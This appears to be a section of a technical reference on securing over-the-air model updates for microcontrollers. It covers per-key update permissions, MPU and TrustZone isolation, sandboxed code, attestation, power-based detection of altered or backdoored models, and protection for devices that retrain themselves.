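Separate signing keys for the firmware and the model limit what a thief can install only if the device enforces the difference, because both keys make equally valid signatures. The device can keep a table like this one in protected flash:

| Key | What it may replace | What it may send |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's firmware key | The firmware, the model and this table | Machine code and data |
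| Manufacturer's model key | The model | A model file |
| Supplier's key | The final layer | 816 bytes of weights and biases |

After verifying a manifest's signature, the device looks up the signing key in a table of the components each key may update, and refuses the manifest if it names a component that key may not update. The device also has to check each command against the table. Otherwise, a supplier's manifest for the final layer could include a command that copies data over the firmware.

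*ASSURED* (Asokan, Nyman and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar feature in TUF. The holder of the main key for approving files can delegate authority over a limited set of them to another key, whose holder can delegate it again. A manufacturer may want to forbid this further delegation in its own table.

These limits hold only if a model file can't exploit a bug in the interpreter to run code. If it can, anyone with the model key has in effect the same control over the device as someone with the firmware key.

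### Rules from the manufacturer and the site operator

The owner of a factory may also want a say in when its machine monitors change. ASSURED, the design by Asokan and colleagues, gives the manufacturer and the site operator separate powers over each update:

1. The manufacturer signs the update's digest and size together with constraints, such as the device model or the identifier of a single device.
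2. It uploads the update to a TUF repository, which untrusted servers can copy.
3. A controller run by the site operator downloads the update and carries out the full TUF checks.
4. The controller applies local rules, such as waiting for a maintenance period, and sends the update to the device over an authenticated channel. Sending it counts as the operator's approval.
5. The device verifies the manufacturer's signature and constraints, then installs the update.
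6. The controller asks the device to prove what it has installed.

The operator could try a new model on one machine before approving it for the rest. An attacker who takes over the controller can't forge an update but can withhold one or choose an old one. The device doesn't do the full TUF checks itself, so it still needs a security counter.

Asokan and colleagues tested the design on a prototype board with a 25 MHz Cortex-M23 processor. Checking an update took 1.8 seconds, instead of 10.7 seconds for the full TUF checks, which need at least six public-key operations. The signed data was 136 bytes instead of 940, or two messages instead of nine on the earlier LoRaWAN link. But the prototype checked only the manufacturer's signature and left out the operator's authenticated channel. On a much faster board that included both, the operator's part took 0.1 of the total 2.56 milliseconds, so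 it probably wouldn't add much time on the prototype.

### Dividing the chip's memory

A memory protection unit (MPU) is a circuit that compares each memory access with a short list of permitted address ranges. Cortex-M chips use one because they lack virtual memory, according to *Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (2025). Firmware could use the MPU to let the interpreter read the model and write to the arena, but not access the radio, the update keys or the rest of flash. If a malformed model made the interpreter write outside the arena, the MPU would block the write, and the firmware could return to the previous model.

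MPU protection fails if the interpreter can change the MPU's settings. *SecuCode* (2018), an update system for tiny devices powered by a radio signal, includes a mode in which the MPU stops the firmware from overwriting the bootloader. To update the bootloader, the firmware turns this protection off and then on again. This mode guards against programming mistakes, but an attacker who controls the firmware could also turn the protection off.

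TrustZone-M, available on some newer Arm microcontrollers, divides the chip into a secure and a non-secure world. *Efficient Control Flow Attestation by Speculating on Control Flow Path Representations* (2025) describes how non-secure code can call secure code only through set entry points and can't alter the secure world's memory. The manufacturer fixes part of the division, and secure code can assign more memory to the secure world. Asokan and colleagues point out that the bootloader can restrict writing to program flash to secure code. Other software then has to install updates through the secure world, which can check the signature first.

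The model and its interpreter generally belong in the non-secure world. Moving them to the secure world would hide the weights from other software, but a bug in the interpreter might then expose the update keys.

Some peripherals have no security settings, so TrustZone-M can't stop either world from using them. TrustZone-M is also easy to misconfigure. *MicroHasTEE* (2026) explains that the developer has to specify the same division between the worlds in several places, including the linker scripts for two firmware images and the settings for the processor and RAM. If these don't match, the device typically reports a fault only when the firmware uses the affected memory, so a short test may miss the error. Many microcontrollers also lack TrustZone, which is why Huckelberry and colleagues left it out of their survey. Of the five boards in this reference's first table, only the Raspberry Pi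 Pico 2 has it.

### Updating code inside a sandbox

Sometimes a new model needs new code, for example to prepare its input differently. Two recent systems let developers replace this code without giving it control of the whole chip.

PURR, which *Microcontroller Software Continuous Deployment* introduced in 2025, adds two layers of protection to RIOT. The first, Pip, uses the MPU to divide memory into partitions, and its developers have proved mathematically that the partitioning works as intended. The second, rBPF, is a small virtual machine that runs the replaceable code. In tests on a Cortex-M board, the partitions made rBPF programs substantially faster and used only a little more memory, probably because the hardware checks memory accesses that the virtual machine would otherwise check in software. PURR can also run the virtual machine directly from flash, which saves RAM. *RIOT over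 PIP* (Amara and Grimaud, 2023) outlines a file system designed for running programs this way.

treVM takes a similar approach without needing special hardware. Lavandier, Buil and colleagues (2026), in *treVM*, package code as "capsules" in WebAssembly, a portable format originally designed for web browsers. A capsule can't use any part of the operating system by default. The developer can give it access to sensors, a timer, random numbers and a log. The virtual machine can also limit how many instructions a capsule runs, so an endless loop doesn't block the device.

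The main drawback is speed. On the CoreMark processor benchmark, the virtual machine scored 18.6 on the Pico 2 and 5.1 on the Nordic nRF52840. Nordic's specification lists a score of 212 for ordinary machine code on the nRF52840, about 40 times the virtual machine's score. If a network slowed down by the same factor, one that normally takes 50 milliseconds would take about two seconds in a capsule. It would be better to keep the network's operators in the firmware and put only the surrounding code in a capsule, but treVM doesn't yet have a function that lets a capsule run a network.

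The virtual machine also needs a lot of memory. Lavandier and colleagues measured these totals on the Nordic board:

| Firmware | Capsule | Flash | RAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network server without treVM | None | 208 KB | 29 KB |
| Capsule that runs once, no system access | 9.6 KB | 560 KB | 60 KB |
| Capsule that runs once, with sensor access | 28.8 KB | 608 KB | 94 KB |
| Permanent capsule, no system access | 34.5 KB | 600 KB | 117 KB |
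| Permanent capsule, with sensor access | 43.2 KB | 626 KB | 130 KB |

The researchers attribute about 208 to 230 KB of the flash to treVM, but that estimate leaves out constant data, and the measured totals rose by 352 to 418 KB. Even the smaller increase wouldn't fit beside the 687 KB keyword-spotting application on a 1 MB chip. RAM use should be easier to reduce, because each capsule had 32 KB of working memory and they expect 16 KB or less to be enough. The largest capsule is almost as big as the 50,000-byte model in the earlier examples, so sending it would take nearly as much radio time.

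treVM's sandbox also depends partly on its update channel. To run faster, the device receives capsules in a processed form called Pulley bytecode. Lavandier and colleagues rely on a trusted translator outside the device to produce only valid bytecode, and propose that the device accept capsules from nobody else. An attacker who stole the translator's credentials could therefore send invalid bytecode and perhaps escape the sandbox. The protection is weakest in the case where the developer needs it most.

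Huckelberry and colleagues list as an open question whether RIOT-ML's extra code could add vulnerabilities. The same question applies to treVM, which adds over six times as much code and data as RIOT-ML's 55 KB of network and security software. Size alone is a poor measure of the risk, because a bug matters more in code that reads files from outside and less if an MPU limits what that code can reach.

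For a developer who only sends new weights, strict file checks and an MPU to confine the interpreter are probably a better use of memory than a virtual machine. A virtual machine makes more sense when an outside supplier has to update code, because that code would otherwise run as machine code with access to much more of the chip.

### Checking a model while it runs

Devices should check the model's digest at every restart, but some run for months without restarting. Hashing 50,000 bytes takes about 78 milliseconds on a 64 MHz chip, so an hourly check would need less than two seconds of processor time a day. If the device copies the weights to RAM, it has to hash the RAM copy, because the network could be using altered weights even when the flash copy is correct.

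If the check pauses halfway through, malicious code on the device can try to hide by restoring the original bytes in the part not yet checked and altering the part already checked. SMART, an earlier design that Asokan and colleagues describe, prevents this by making the check impossible to interrupt. But a keyword spotter that can't respond to its microphone for 78 milliseconds may lose some sound.

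The device can also prove its state to a server, a process called remote attestation. The server sends a random number, and the device combines it with the digest of its memory and authenticates the result with a secret key. The random number stops an attacker from replaying an old answer. Only the attestation code should be able to read the key, or malicious software could authenticate a false digest. ASSURED's prototype took half a second to produce its answer at 25 MHz.

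Attestation can reveal that someone has changed the model, but it can't detect a backdoor in the signed model, because the digest still matches the server's reference value.

### Limiting what an answer can do

The firmware can restrict what the device does with the model's output, which helps even if the model has a backdoor. If a machine monitor can stop a production line, the firmware could require a second sensor to confirm the fault, or let the model stop the line only once an hour and then call a person. A voice-controlled lock could require a code as well as the spoken word.

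These rules stop a model from causing too many actions, but not from causing too few. A monitor with a bad model might never report a fault, so the firmware also needs an alarm that doesn't use the model, such as one that sounds whenever vibration exceeds a fixed level. The rules and the alarm threshold should be in the firmware, where someone with only the model key can't change them.

### Detecting a changed model from its power use

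Paul and Zuzak (2025), in *Michscan*, check a model from outside by measuring the chip's power use, which varies slightly with the numbers it processes. They designed the method for customers who license a model and can't inspect its weights. Before installation, the tester prepares a reference:

1. They put a small resistor in the chip's power supply and record the voltage across it while the trusted model processes the same input 500 times.
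2. They filter out everything except a narrow band of frequencies where the chip's activity stands out from the noise, at 225 kHz in this experiment.
3. They choose one recording as a template and calculate how closely each of the other 499 matches it.

To check the device later, they record the same input at least five more times and compare those recordings with the template. The Mann–Whitney U test then estimates how likely the observed difference would be if the model hadn't changed.

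Paul and Zuzak tried this on a Cortex-M4 chip with four small networks, including a DS-CNN keyword spotter. For each network, they made 100 altered versions with each of three attacks: a backdoor, retraining of the final layer on false labels, and changes to four values in the final layer. With five recordings per check, the method detected all 1,200 altered models and raised no false alarms in 400 checks of unaltered ones. In a separate test on a digit-recognition network, it detected changes to a single bit.

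With three recordings, the method missed 84 of the 100 four-value attacks for the keyword spotter and wrongly flagged 77 of 100 unaltered models. The false alarms are puzzling because the researchers set the threshold at a probability of 0.00001, so a valid test should raise a false alarm about once in 100,000 checks, however few recordings it uses. Using fewer recordings should increase only the number of missed attacks. Either the recordings don't meet the test's assumptions or something else in the procedure changed, so the perfect scores with five recordings need an independent repeat.

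Michscan would also be hard to use with over-the-air updates. Each device needs its own reference, made in a trusted setting, and a new one after every model update. Measuring the voltage requires fast sampling equipment, which took 96 million samples a second in the experiment. An attacker who can change the device's code might recognise the test input and run the original model only for that input. A developer who has the correct digest can check the model more easily by hashing it. Power measurements are more useful when nobody can trust the device to calculate its own hash.

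### Devices that train themselves

Some devices adjust their model's weights after installation, for example to learn a new wake word. The model then no longer matches its signed digest, so a device that requires a match will reject its own changes. Skipping the check would allow those changes, but also anyone else's.

*What changes after deployment?* (Pavan, Pezzarossa and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 70 works on training in small devices. In the usual design, a fixed network extracts features for a small classifier that the device can train. The developer can sign the fixed network as usual, which partly solves the problem. In the 50,000-byte keyword model, the signature would still cover 49,184 bytes and leave only the 816-byte final layer open to change. But that layer can force any answer, so it needs its own protection.

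The right protection depends on how often the device trains. A device that learns a wake word once can then calculate a new digest, store it securely and lock the weights. Pavan and colleagues also describe a pressure sensor that keeps adjusting to gradual changes in its readings, so no digest stays valid for long. The sensor could instead calculate a message authentication code after each training session, with a key that only the training software can use.

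*On-Device Vision Training, Deployment, and Inference on a Thumb-Sized Microcontroller* (Ellis, 2026) describes a project with no such protection. A camera board costing $15 to $40 learns to distinguish three kinds of object from about 90 images in nine minutes, and saves the network's 20,595 parameters to a memory card. At start-up, the board uses the parameters on the card if there are any, otherwise those built into the firmware, and random ones if it has neither.

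The paper describes no signature, digest or version check for the file on the card. As described, anyone who can insert a card can replace the model, even on a board that accepts only signed firmware. The file contains only numbers, so it can't add code. It doesn't include the class names, so weights trained with "cup" and "pen" in the opposite order would load and give the wrong labels.

Loading the card first makes sense for teaching and prototypes, because users can retrain the device without rebuilding its firmware. Ellis writes that the system isn't ready for high-volume production but considers it suitable for small businesses. A business that uses it should reverse the order, so that the board starts with the built-in weights and switches to those on the card only if the file has a valid authentication code.

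No single remedy is enough for a device that trains itself:

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sign the fixed layers | Changes to most of the model | A bad final layer |
| Lock the weights after training once | Later changes | Mistakes made during that training |
| Authenticate the trained weights with the device's own key | Weights from another source | Misleading training data, or theft of the key |
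| Add a counter to the authenticated data | A return to old trained weights | An attacker who can also reset the counter |
| Limit how far each weight can move | Sudden, large changes | Small changes to many weights |
| Test the model on stored examples | Obvious loss of accuracy | Backdoors and unusual inputs |
| Keep a signed copy of the original classifier | Permanent damage | The device loses what it has learned |

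Misleading training data is the hardest of these problems to solve, because the device's own software writes the bad weights and authenticates them correctly. Someone who repeatedly plays the wrong sounds could teach a keyword spotter to ignore a word. Pavan and colleagues note that developers can't validate a self-trained model before the device uses it, and correctly labelled examples are scarce in the field.

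An over-the-air update that replaces the fixed layers may stop the trained classifier from working, because the classifier learned from the old layers' features. The device can retrain the classifier if it has kept the original recordings. Some of the systems in the survey keep only compressed features to save memory, and these also came from the old layers. A device that does this has to collect new examples or go back to the classifier supplied with the update.
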